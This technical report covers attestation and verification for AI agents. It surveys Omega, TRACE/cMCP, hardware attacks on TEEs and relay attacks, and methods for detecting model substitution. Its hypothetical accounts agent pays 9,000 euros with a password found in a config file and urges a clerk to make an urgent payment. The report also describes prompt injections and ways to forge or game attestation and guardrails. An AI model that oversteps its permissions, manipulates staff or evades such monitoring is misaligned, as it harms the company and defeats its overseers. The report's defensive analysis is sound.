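Even a guardrail that runs correctly may make the wrong decision. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard caught 54% of unsafe content, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest contractor can also test replies against a private copy until one gets through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

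### Replayed answers and selected runs

The value d = Hash(x, r) links an answer to a question, but its inputs do not include a random number from the verifier. On Monday the company asks, "Is account 4417 approved for payment?" and receives a yes with a valid report. The supplier closes the account on Wednesday. If the company asks the same question on Friday, the contractor can send Monday's answer and report again, and all three checks pass.

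Nitro reports contain their creation time, so the company could reject old ones, although Jin and colleagues don't list this check. The company could also add a random number to each question. Because d covers the question, a report from Monday would then fail if it were reused on Friday.

That remedy doesn't work in the OpenClaw demonstration, which computes d from the response alone, without x, so a report for the answer "Yes, go ahead" would fit any question. The contractor could obtain one by asking whether to check an invoice, then present it to the company as the report for a question about paying 48,000 euros to account 9902.

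A random number also does not stop the contractor from choosing among several runs. The contractor can send the same question, including its random number, to the enclave 20 times, get 20 different answers, each with a valid report, and forward the one it likes. If the guardrail misses a certain kind of bad answer one time in ten, independently on each run, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. At the speeds measured with Llama Guard, 20 runs would take just over a minute. The contractor could also change the private agent between runs, since m doesn't cover it.

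To prevent this, the enclave has to answer each question only once. It can keep a list of the questions it has answered, but the contractor could start a second enclave with an empty list. So the company would first have to check a report containing one enclave's public key, then encrypt the question to that key. Only that enclave could read the question, and its list would keep it from answering twice. The contractor could still withhold the answer, but the company would notice it was missing.

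This design does not suit a bot on Telegram, the messaging service used in the demonstration, because the contractor reads and forwards every message there. The company would need its own software to encrypt questions and check reports.

### Attesting models, tools and other agents

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a more ambitious system that includes an encrypted connection from the user into the TEE. Omega is designed for agents that depend on several organisations. One may supply the model, another the agent's instructions and a third the tools, while a cloud provider runs the machine.

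Omega places many agents in one AMD virtual machine that the hardware protects from the cloud provider. An NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in confidential mode runs the model, so Omega can hash the weights it loads instead of relying on the model's name. The virtual machine has three levels of privilege. A small trusted monitor has the most, the agents and model service have the least, and the platform software, which includes a component that enforces the user's rules, is in between.

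The user checks the platform once. The user's software sends a random number and receives an AMD report containing that number, a digest of the graphics processor's own report, and a digest of a public key for the encrypted connection. The AMD signature covers all three, so an intruder cannot attach a report from another graphics processor without invalidating the signature.

For each task, Omega then adds a smaller report that covers the application's code, the model, other data such as fine-tuned weights, the agent's policy, the user's policy, the input, the result and another random number from the user. Omega measures the lasting parts once and reuses their digests, so only the input, the user's policy and the result need hashing each time. Bodea and colleagues measured these times:

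| Attested part | Time |
|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds |

Attestation would take almost 26 seconds on the first request and about a fifth of a second on later ones if the earlier results were stored.

Omega can also start a new agent in about 0.1 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for an agent that needs its own protected virtual machine. In a test where agents performed tasks on websites, each turn took 5% to 20% less time with Omega than with one protected virtual machine per agent, but 36% more time than with ordinary containers, which gave no protection from the cloud provider.

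Other agents in the same application are part of the code that Omega measures, but tools are harder to measure. Bodea and colleagues require tools to pass measurement before they influence an agent, and they list "tool attestation" as the defence against altered tools. But the report contents they describe do not include a tool's digest. Omega also cannot measure a program on a payment firm's machine unless that machine produces its own report. Bodea and colleagues did not test attacks that use altered tools because they considered the design sufficient to stop them, so there is little evidence for their claim about tools.

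The tests instead covered five other attacks, in which hidden instructions tried to make the agent misuse its tools. Between 90% and 100% of attempts succeeded without Omega's rules, and none succeeded with them. The researchers wrote a suitable rule for each attack, such as a list of permitted email addresses, so the result depends on having anticipated each attack.

In one attack, which resembles a danger for the accounts agent, the user asked for a transfer of 125 dollars and a hidden instruction told the model to add 1,000 to the amount. Omega's rule required the user to confirm the transfer, which prevents the loss only if the user reads the amount. The rules also only partly restored the agent's usefulness. The best of three models made the correct tool call for 99% of normal requests. This fell to 71% for requests with hidden instructions and rose to 81% when Omega blocked the harmful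 calls.

Bodea and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that an accepted task report must come from a genuine Omega instance that computed the result. The proof covers the protocol's design, not its code, and assumes that the hardware reports are sound and that the connection to Omega's registry of approved software is secure.

The prototype did not implement the design's three privilege levels, and the team evaluated it without the measured boot that would connect the hardware report to the platform software. They estimated that privilege switching would add at most 0.03% to the running time, so the performance figures are plausible for a finished system. But nobody has yet tested whether an agent could break into the platform software.

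The cloud provider can't read the encrypted requests or results, so picking a favourable answer is also much harder for it than it was for the contractor. However, the protocol doesn't require Omega to reject a second request with the same random number.

### TRACE

Omega's reports use their own format, so the bank would need special software to check them. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt at a common format. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE introduced it in June 2026 with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and the foundation would govern it.

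The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition. The foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated systems download packages too, so this figure does not measure how many companies use TRACE.

A TRACE record is a signed token in an existing IETF format for attestation claims. AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's own page, gives an example for a payments agent. These are its main fields:

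| Field | Contents | What a verifier needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| runtime | Type of TEE and its measurement | The hardware report, its certificates and a reference value |
| model | Provider, name, version and digest of the weights | The weights, or a digest signed by their developer |
| policy | Digest of the rules and whether they were enforced | An approved copy of the rules |
| data_class | "confidential" | The data and the company's classification rules |
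| tool_transcript | Digest of the list of tool calls, and a count of 3 | The list |
| build_provenance | Build service, digest and SLSA level | The build service's trusted key |
| appraisal | A verifier's verdict, "affirming" | That verifier's trusted key |

Other fields contain the agent's identity, the time of issue, a public key and the address of the record's entry in a transparency log.

AgenTrust describes each field as independently verifiable without contacting the issuer, but the third column shows how much else a verifier needs. The example names a Claude model, whose weights Anthropic does not publish, so neither a bank nor the company running the agent could recompute the weights digest. The gateway could at most copy a value that Anthropic supplied.

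The time of issue illustrates the same difficulty. It corresponds to 23 June 2025, but the log entry's address contains 23 June 2026. This is presumably a slip in the sample, but a real record could contain the same mistake and still have a valid signature. The example also has no random number from a verifier, so it suits a later audit better than a live check before a payment.

The reference software for TRACE is cMCP, a gateway that can run in a TEE and check each MCP call against written rules. Its records show which tools the agent called, how the policy decided each call, and which set of rules the gateway had loaded, according to *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, published in July by OPAQUE's Siddique (2026). Covering the tool server's side remains future work. The gateway signs one record per session by default, but a company can configure it to sign one per call.

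The agent ordinarily runs outside the TEE and sends its calls to the gateway inside, so the measurement in a cMCP record is evidence about the gateway. A reader of the example might mistake it for evidence about the payments agent.

A verifier must also check how the gateway measured itself. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), a newer description of the software, the gateway hashes its installed code, rules and settings at startup and puts the digest in the part of the hardware report that software can fill in. An altered gateway could put the approved digest there instead, so the bank can rely on the digest only if a separate measurement, made before the gateway ran, covers the program that computed it. The gateway has an optional setting for an expected hardware measurement, but none of the options listed for the record-checking command supplies one, so the bank would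 have to compare the reported measurement with the expected one itself.

Other settings can make a record much weaker than it looks:

- In advisory mode, the gateway logs a forbidden call but lets it proceed.
- In silent mode, it neither logs nor blocks anything.
- In software mode, it signs records without any hardware report.
- By default, it treats a hardware report as fresh for 24 hours.

In June, *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* (2026) described a gateway that looked for AMD hardware first, then Intel, then a TPM, and ran without any of them if it had to. The newer version is safer in one respect, because it won't start without hardware unless somebody turns on its development mode. But it now checks for Azure's confidential machines, then a TPM, and only then AMD or Intel protection, although AgenTrust rates the TPM's assurance as medium and the others' as high. A company whose machine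 has a TPM as well as AMD or Intel protection should select the AMD or Intel option by name.

Siddique reports that the team checked its AMD and Intel verifiers against genuine reports from Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but had not done this for its TPM verifier. He acknowledges that attestation depends on the chip maker and cannot show that a policy is the right one. Attestation narrows the set of parties to trust but "does not reduce that set to nobody".

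### When a gateway's log is complete

A TRACE record with a call count of three shows that the gateway handled three calls. The agent may have made a fourth payment by another route, even if the gateway runs in a TEE.

An attested gateway can support a stronger conclusion if it is the only thing able to perform the action. For payments, the company and bank could arrange this with a key:

1. The gateway creates a signing key inside the TEE and never exports it.
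2. The bank checks a hardware report that contains the public key, then registers that key as the only one allowed to order payments from the account.
3. The measured code writes a record before it signs any order.

Every payment the bank accepts from that account must then have had a record. Under this arrangement, the company has no banking password like the one the agent in the earlier example found in a configuration file and used to pay 9,000 euros without leaving a receipt.

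A banking password given only to the gateway would be weaker than a key created inside the TEE, because no hardware report can show that all other copies of the password are gone. With the key, the bank needs to trust only the TEE and the measured code. The bank must also close every other way of ordering payments, such as the finance director's web login, or the gateway's log would miss payments made without its key.

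The host stores the gateway's log, so it can delete the newest entries or restart the gateway from an old copy of its data. The gateway should therefore put a running number and the log's latest digest in each signed order, so that comparing the log with the bank's copies reveals whether the newest entries are missing. If the host starts two copies of the gateway from the same saved data, both may issue an order numbered 413, and the bank can refuse the second.

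The gateway must hold the key that authorizes the action. If the company runs its own payment tool and that tool holds the key registered with the bank, anyone who takes over the tool's server can make payments without the gateway. A tool that accepts scripts has a similar problem, because the gateway may record one call while the script makes 50 payments. In both cases the gateway should sign each order itself and leave the tool only to deliver it.

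Many actions need no special credentials. For example, an agent can send the company's list of payees to any website that accepts text. To support completeness for such actions, the gateway has to control the agent's only route to the network, and the verifier needs evidence that it does. Omega's design provides some of this evidence, because its agents have no direct network access and must send each message through the platform software. The component that confines the agents is part of the measured system, so a report can cover it. However, the tested prototype lacked the privilege levels meant to protect that component.

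An agent outside the TEE is harder to confine. The company could set its firewall to block every destination except the gateway, but an intruder who controls the host can remove that rule, and the gateway's report would not change. A firewall on a separate machine would still work, but the verifier would need evidence about that machine too. cMCP includes an experimental sandbox for agents on Linux, but it also depends on the host if it runs outside the TEE.

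Even an agent with no other network route can act through people. It could tell the clerk that a supplier needs an urgent payment of 9,000 euros, and the clerk could transfer the money from another account. The gateway would record the message if it went through the gateway, but not the payment.

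## Attacks on hardware attestation

All six of the bank's checks on a hardware report assume that the platform's signing key has never left the chip. Suppose the company owns the accounts agent's machine and extracts that key. It can then run an altered harness on an ordinary computer with no TEE and forge the report. The company fills in the measurement of the approved release, the newest firmware version, and a digest covering both the bank's random number and the company's own public key, then signs the report with the extracted key. The signature leads back to the chip maker's root certificate and every value matches, so the bank accepts the report and encrypts its messages to a key that the company holds outside any TEE.

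An attacker who extracts one attestation key can sign any number of attestation reports, for any software, whereas someone who steals a recorder's key can forge only that recorder's receipts.

### Three attacks on encrypted memory

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. All three work against SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

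| Attack | Hardware | What the interposer does | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Reads encrypted data on its way to and from memory | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Redirects protected addresses | Under $50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Reads encrypted data on its way to and from memory | Under $1,000 |

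The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media. The team then used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that relies on SGX to hide customers' data from the people who run its machines. The network sent the team's node a secret that the genuine nodes share. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, lists Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE as the other networks the team attacked.

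Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which uses an interposer to corrupt encrypted memory or replace it with an older copy. Researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025) say that WireTap mainly attacks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly attacks integrity. Intel acknowledges that either attack could expose SGX attestation keys.

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the WireTap attack to current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. They extracted an Intel key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", the highest level of trust that Intel's checks can return. They also forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, which passed verification at that level. A bank that compared the measurements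 with approved ones would have rejected the report, but a forger can enter the approved measurements just as easily.

The Ritual employee puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of a three-minute attack. According to that description, the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel, which someone who owns the machine can do.

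Chuang and colleagues showed how a forger could attack several real systems. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum, uses TDX to prevent its machines' operators from exploiting the orders passing through. With a forged report, a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of customers undetected. The Ritual employee notes that this test used a non-production copy of BuilderNet, and that a forged report also passed the checks of Automata, a company whose software verifies reports for many blockchain projects.

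Chuang and colleagues also stole keys in two attacks that did not involve forged reports. In the first, they took a node's private key directly from Secret's protected program, which gave them the network's master key. In the second, they extracted signing keys from ordinary cryptographic software in a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest processors. If the accounts agent's recorder ran in such a virtual machine, an attacker could target its key in the same way and, if successful, sign false receipts while the machine continued to produce genuine hardware reports.

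### Why encrypted memory leaks

Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. If x is a piece of data, a its address and K the memory key, the processor stores

c = E(K, a, x)

Encrypting the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this determinism as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

Suppose the harness stores "yes" or "no" at a fixed address to show whether a manager has approved a payment. An attacker who watches that address cannot decrypt the values, but can see that there are only two different ciphertexts. If the attacker knows that the manager approved one of the payments, they know which ciphertext means "yes" and can read every later decision. Plain digests of invoice amounts have a similar weakness.

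Signing software often processes a key a few bits at a time, looking up an entry in a small table for each group. An attacker who can tell which entry the software fetched learns those bits. Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's key this way from a single signature.

Encryption that produced a different ciphertext on every write would prevent this comparison. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger protection but could cover only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel switched to deterministic encryption to support up to a terabyte on servers. Chuang and colleagues say that combining that capacity with the earlier protection needs more research.

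The server designs also lack freshness, which means the processor cannot tell current data from an old copy at the same address. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) exploits this with an interposer that drops selected writes. Its parts cost $159, and it runs at DDR5 memory's normal speed, so it is harder to notice than earlier devices that had to slow the memory down.

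An attacker using DDRop can start an altered harness in a TDX virtual machine and replace the stored launch measurement with the approved release's. The processor then signs a report containing the false measurement. The signing key never leaves the chip, so there is no stolen key to revoke.

Intel offers a stronger memory mode, called cryptographic integrity, that detects some tampering. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it would stop an attacker from corrupting other customers' virtual machines, but not from forging the measurement of the attacker's own. The bank should worry about this forgery because the company could use it to lie about its own agent. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

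### Borrowed graphics processors

An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode signs its report with its own key, so an attacker can't use a compromised Intel or AMD key to forge that report. But the verifier also needs to know that the agent is using that GPU, and relies on the attested software in the CPU's TEE to confirm this. In Omega, for example, an attacker who could forge the AMD report could insert the digest of any GPU's report into it.

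Chuang and colleagues used an Intel processor and dstack, Phala's software for running programs under TDX, to present an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own. They then ran a programming notebook and a chat program for a language model with no TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. A customer of that chat program would have had valid evidence from two chip makers that the prompts were private, even though the operator could read them.

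### Relay attacks

Sometimes a genuine report from an intact machine can vouch for a connection to a different one. A simple relay attack on the bank works like this:

1. The bank connects to an attacker's machine, believing it to be the company's TEE, and sends a random number, q.
2. The attacker passes q to a genuine TEE running the approved harness.
3. That TEE returns a valid report containing q.
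4. The attacker forwards the report to the bank.

The report correctly shows that an approved harness is running somewhere, but the bank's connection ends on the attacker's machine. Including the TEE's public key in the report helps, because the attacker doesn't have the matching private key. If the attacker obtains that key, the relay can work again.

The problem has become urgent because several products include the report in the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on keys for an encrypted connection. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an Internet-Draft by Sardar, Bu and colleagues (August 2026), examines seven ways of tying the report to the connection. Using ProVerif, a protocol checker like Tamarin, they found all seven insecure. Their analysis suggests that a report made during the handshake may not guarantee a link to the key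 that later encrypts the application's data. They recommend making the report after the handshake and argue that a secure link must involve a secret shared by the two ends of the connection.

The first official vulnerability entry, CVE-2026-33697, appeared on 26 March 2026 for the product Cocos AI, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Its title refers to "extracted ephemeral TLS keys", so the attacker first has to obtain a temporary key from a genuine connection. On 29 July, Edgeless Systems published an advisory for its product Contrast, with a score of 7.4. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* also lists Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp as affected.

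Tschofenig, Sheffer and others proposed a standard for attestation within the handshake but withdrew the draft on 23 July. A proposed successor links the attestation report to the connection differently and adds a second report after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues object that the new link still contains no shared secret. They accept that the second report may prevent relays, but see no reason to keep the first if it does. The IETF has not endorsed either side's draft.

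Sardar and colleagues take a side in this argument, and some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They expect further vulnerabilities to score as high as 9.8, but these scores are their own preliminary estimates. They cite an entry by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as independent acknowledgement, although it has the same title, date and score as the CVE. They also call attestation in TLS one of the weakest links in the field because the CVE's score of 7.5 is higher than the scores of several hardware attacks. But their list has no score for TEE.fail, because Intel and AMD treat it as out of scope and nobody assigned it a CVE. The ProVerif results and the vendors' advisories are better reasons to take the flaw seriously.

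### Forgery by software alone

The memory attacks require somebody to open the server. In 2026, researchers also forged AMD reports using only control of the host's software.

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a firmware update would give the chip a new attestation key. In simplified form, each chip has a secret root seed, s₂₅₅, and computes the seed for each older firmware version from the next newer one:

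sᵥ = H(sᵥ₊₁)

Firmware version 20 receives the secret s₂₀. An attacker who breaks into that version can hash s₂₀ to get s₁₉ but cannot compute s₂₁, which would require reversing the hash function. After an update to version 21, a verifier can reject version 20 and stop relying on the exposed key.

The scheme fails if an attacker gets the root seed, from which they can compute every other seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the root seed on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They first ran their own code on the chip's security processor, through a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021, and then exploited missing write protection to get the seed. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to install old firmware, which a server's remote management tools can provide. AMD published a notice about the first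 stage in May 2026.

Another group of attacks makes AMD's security processor work with misdirected or outdated data. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one in which a malicious host passes the processor's start-up checks but leaves important memory protections uninitialised. The host can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge its reports. Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that the host must control both the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) gives a malicious hypervisor similar access to the memory of a virtual machine that has passed attestation.

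Flaws like these can often be fixed. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the updates released in November and December 2025 for an earlier routing flaw, along with the minimum firmware version a verifier should require for each processor family. For the EPYC 7003 series, the minimum is 29 (1D in hexadecimal). The bank must enforce that minimum itself, since a server with older firmware still produces validly signed reports. The EPYC 7003 series is the Milan generation, so anyone who has extracted a chip's root seed can sign a report claiming version 29 without installing the update.

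### Vendor replies and defences

Intel and AMD do not promise that their server TEEs will withstand attackers with physical access. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel wrote that the new research did not change its view that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces no planned mitigations. After DDRop, both companies again said that physical attacks were out of scope. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so servers already sold with them will remain exposed to these attacks.

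AMD responded differently to BadRAM, a 2024 attack that makes a memory module appear larger than it is. AMD assigned the attack a CVE with a score of 5.3, and KU Leuven reports that Intel and AMD both released software fixes. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists some ways to carry out the attack without physical access, which may explain why AMD considered it in scope.

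Intel also plans to drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* notes that the company did not give security as a reason. The change wouldn't solve the problem, since TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX. Phala also announced a move away from SGX after WireTap. It wrote that dstack was unaffected because it did not use SGX, but TEE.fail broke dstack's guarantees through TDX.

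There is no fix for the memory, so the main defence is to control who can reach it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends running attested services at a third party with no incentive to cheat either side. It describes large cloud providers as natural candidates because they guard their data centres closely.

The verifier then needs evidence that the machine is in such a place, which an ordinary Intel or AMD report does not contain. The Ritual employee points out that Google publishes the firmware for its TDX machines, so anyone could run it at home and get a report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre. Microsoft's Azure adds a signature that identifies the machine as its own. Amazon does the same for Nitro enclaves, but these do not encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's TEEs do.

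Intel has specified a similar signature, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, that any hosting company could use to vouch for a particular processor. When the Ritual employee wrote, the tools for it were not yet available and AMD had announced no equivalent. An alternative, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm where a machine is, which is difficult for large numbers of processors.

A list of known machines works because a key extracted from one chip can sign only under that chip's identity. If the bank accepts reports only from 50 listed processors in a guarded data centre, it will reject reports signed with a key from a second-hand server. The list fails if somebody extracted a key from one of the 50 before it reached the data centre. Under Intel's scheme, a factory reset gives a processor a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one, so a provider could guard against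 this by resetting each machine on arrival.

Revocation works similarly but requires somebody to discover the theft. Once the chip maker knows which key has leaked, it can tell verifiers to reject that key. A careful thief gives the chip maker little reason to look, because the machine in the TEE.fail attack still had fully trusted status. The bank could limit the damage by accepting each endorsement for only a few months, but an attacker who still had access to the machine could extract the new key too.

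### Who can touch the machine

The same hardware report is worth more against some people than others.

| Who might cheat | Control of host software | Physical access | What the bank must rely on besides the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | After a break-in | Usually none | Current firmware and no unknown flaws |
| Cloud provider | Full | Through its staff | The provider's honesty and its controls on staff |
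| Operator that owns the machine | Full | Unlimited and unobserved | Very little |

Attestation was designed for the first two rows, and it still makes an intruder's work much harder. An intruder who controls the host's operating system can try the software attacks, but most also need control of the hypervisor or firmware, and updates can block many of them. The intruder would have to get into the building or bribe someone who works there to fit an interposer.

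A cloud provider already has both kinds of access. A technician with a few minutes alone at a server could install DDRop, and De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by the authorities. The provider has a strong commercial reason to prevent this, because it could lose many customers if one case were exposed. But relying on that incentive still means trusting the provider, and TEEs are often marketed as removing the need to trust it at all.

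An operator that owns the machine can attack it for as long as it likes without anyone noticing. If the bank accepts reports from any genuine chip, the operator can instead buy another server and extract a key from that one. The contractor in the proof-of-guardrail example could not have used these memory attacks, because it rented its enclave from Amazon and never had access to the hardware.

Ownership also matters when the bank registers a gateway's key after checking its hardware report. If the company owns the gateway's machine, it can forge the report, register a key it holds itself, and order payments without first writing a record. The report is then no longer evidence that every order had a record. To prevent this, the bank could register only gateways hosted by a provider the company does not control, and require that provider's signature identifying the machine.

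## Evidence about the model's output and the agent's behaviour

Even if the accounts agent runs in a guarded data centre, its hardware report is genuine, and every digest in its manifest matches, the company still doesn't know whether the model it pays for wrote the reply that led to a payment, or whether the agent kept to its assigned job. The manifest lists a rented model only by name, and a digest of the harness doesn't record what the harness did with this morning's invoices.

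### Testing a rented model from outside

A provider can save money by answering with a smaller model, or with a quantised copy, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits. The company could try to detect this by sending questions and studying the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues tried the usual tests on quantised copies of open models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025).

| Test | Result |
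|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model for its size or quantisation | Success rates below 5% |
| Compare many answers statistically with genuine ones | No better than chance when 20% of answers came from the quantised copy |
| Compare benchmark scores | Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a knowledge test, and its quantised copy 77.8% |

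Cruder substitutions are easier to detect. In earlier research, classifiers could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to its words is a more sensitive test than comparing the words alone, but many providers don't reveal these probabilities, and the auditor needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison.

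A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The company can make this harder by using ordinary invoices as tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a newer test for relays, which resell access to other companies' models. The test covers 16 models from 10 families and is meant to estimate the share of requests a relay diverts. It still needs a reference endpoint, a service that the auditor trusts to run the genuine model.

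### Running the model again

If the weights are public, an auditor can repeat the computation:

1. Download the weights and check their digest.
2. Obtain the full prompt, the settings and any random seed.
3. Run the model.
4. Compare the new reply with the recorded one.

This costs about as much as the original reply. The difficulty is in the comparison, because computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic. Many models use a format called bf16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, so the next number after 256 is 258. If a computer rounds to bf16 after every addition, the order of the additions changes the answer:

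(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Graphics processors usually keep more digits than this while adding, but the rounding still depends on the order of the additions. As in training, that order can vary from run to run, and it also depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in progress.

Most of these differences are harmless. But when two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token. Cai and colleagues compared several hosted services with their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 prompts, always taking the highest-scoring token. The replies never matched exactly, so an auditor who demanded identical text would accuse honest providers.

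For a less strict check, an auditor can feed the recorded reply back into the model and confirm that each token ranked at or near the top. This is also faster, because the model can process a finished text in one pass instead of generating it token by token. But if the model gave almost equal probability to paying an invoice and to asking the clerk about it, the looser check lets a dishonest host choose the payment and still pass.

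### Compact records of internal values

The host can also record some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, and let the auditor compare them. Storing them all takes too much space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the final activations of Llama 3.1-70B for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens would fill 6.7 terabytes. A SHA-256 digest of the activations would be small, but the slightest difference in rounding would change it.

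TOPLOC instead makes a fingerprint that tolerates small differences. Every 32 tokens, the host takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large values least. If the value at position iⱼ is vⱼ, the host finds a polynomial P such that

P(iⱼ mod m) = vⱼ for all 128 values.

It chooses m so that no two positions have the same remainder. The polynomial's 128 coefficients and m together take 258 bytes, whereas a list of positions and values would take 768.

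The auditor needs the weights, the full prompt and the reply. They run the text through the model in one pass on their own machine, find the 128 largest values, and compare these with the polynomial's values at the same positions. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The auditor rejects the reply if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

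| Comparison | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on various processors and software | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no errors in these tests, which included models of up to 70 billion parameters. They chose the thresholds after measuring the differences between honest runs, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be on new data. The gap between 28 and 67 is still wide, but the gap is much narrower for 8-bit quantisation, which they think the auditor may detect reliably only on matching hardware and software. Small changes to a prompt or to the weights are also hard to detect.

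In a comparison using Llama-2-13B, making the TOPLOC fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking it took 81 milliseconds. But TOPLOC has a serious gap, which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. The host can let a cheaper model write the reply, run the finished text through the expensive model once, and fingerprint that run. The auditor will get matching values, because the expensive model did process that text. A dishonest operator could also write "pay account 9902" by hand and get a valid fingerprint for it the same way. The auditor therefore also has to check that the model would plausibly have chosen those words.

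*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC on computers owned by strangers, with an additional check on sampling, the random choice of each token. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Validators could save more time by checking only some batches, chosen at random, because the owners did not know which ones would be checked. If validators check one batch in ten, someone who cheats on 50 batches has about a 0.5% chance that none of those batches is checked.

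SVIP, an older method, spares the auditor from running the full model. A trusted party trains a small extra model that turns the large model's activations into a fingerprint, which the client checks against a label computed from the prompt. A secret that changes regularly is meant to stop the provider from faking the fingerprint. Ong and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, report that SVIP wrongly accepts 3% of dishonest replies and rejects 4.4% of honest ones. Their main objection, that a provider may be able to get the secret by signing up as a client, is sound.

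### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets the verifier check a reply without the weights or a graphics processor. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which, like a digest, fixes them. It then runs the model, commits to the intermediate values, and proves that each step follows from the last. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing beyond the correctness of these steps, so the provider can keep its weights secret.

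Multiplying large matrices is most of a model's work, and a simple check shows how a verifier can avoid repeating it. Suppose the provider claims that C = AB. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

The test takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, which is far less work than computing AB. If C is wrong and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the test passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime.

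*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses sumcheck, a related but more elaborate test that does not require the verifier to read the matrices. The prover gets its random numbers by hashing its own commitments, so it cannot choose favourable ones. Lookup tables handle operations that are not simple sums and products. Sable also keeps every total too small to wrap round past p, because a wrong total could otherwise pass as correct.

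Sable uses a version of the model that calculates only with integers, which gives exactly the same answer on every machine. An auditor who has the weights could also re-run this version and require an identical reply. However, the integer version does not exactly match the original model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two had the same top choice of token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. For two Qwen3 models, the integer version's scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals'.

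The largest proofs so far come from FlashProve, which Anthropic and several partners released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. The table compares FlashProve with Sable and with zkLLM, an older system.

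| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
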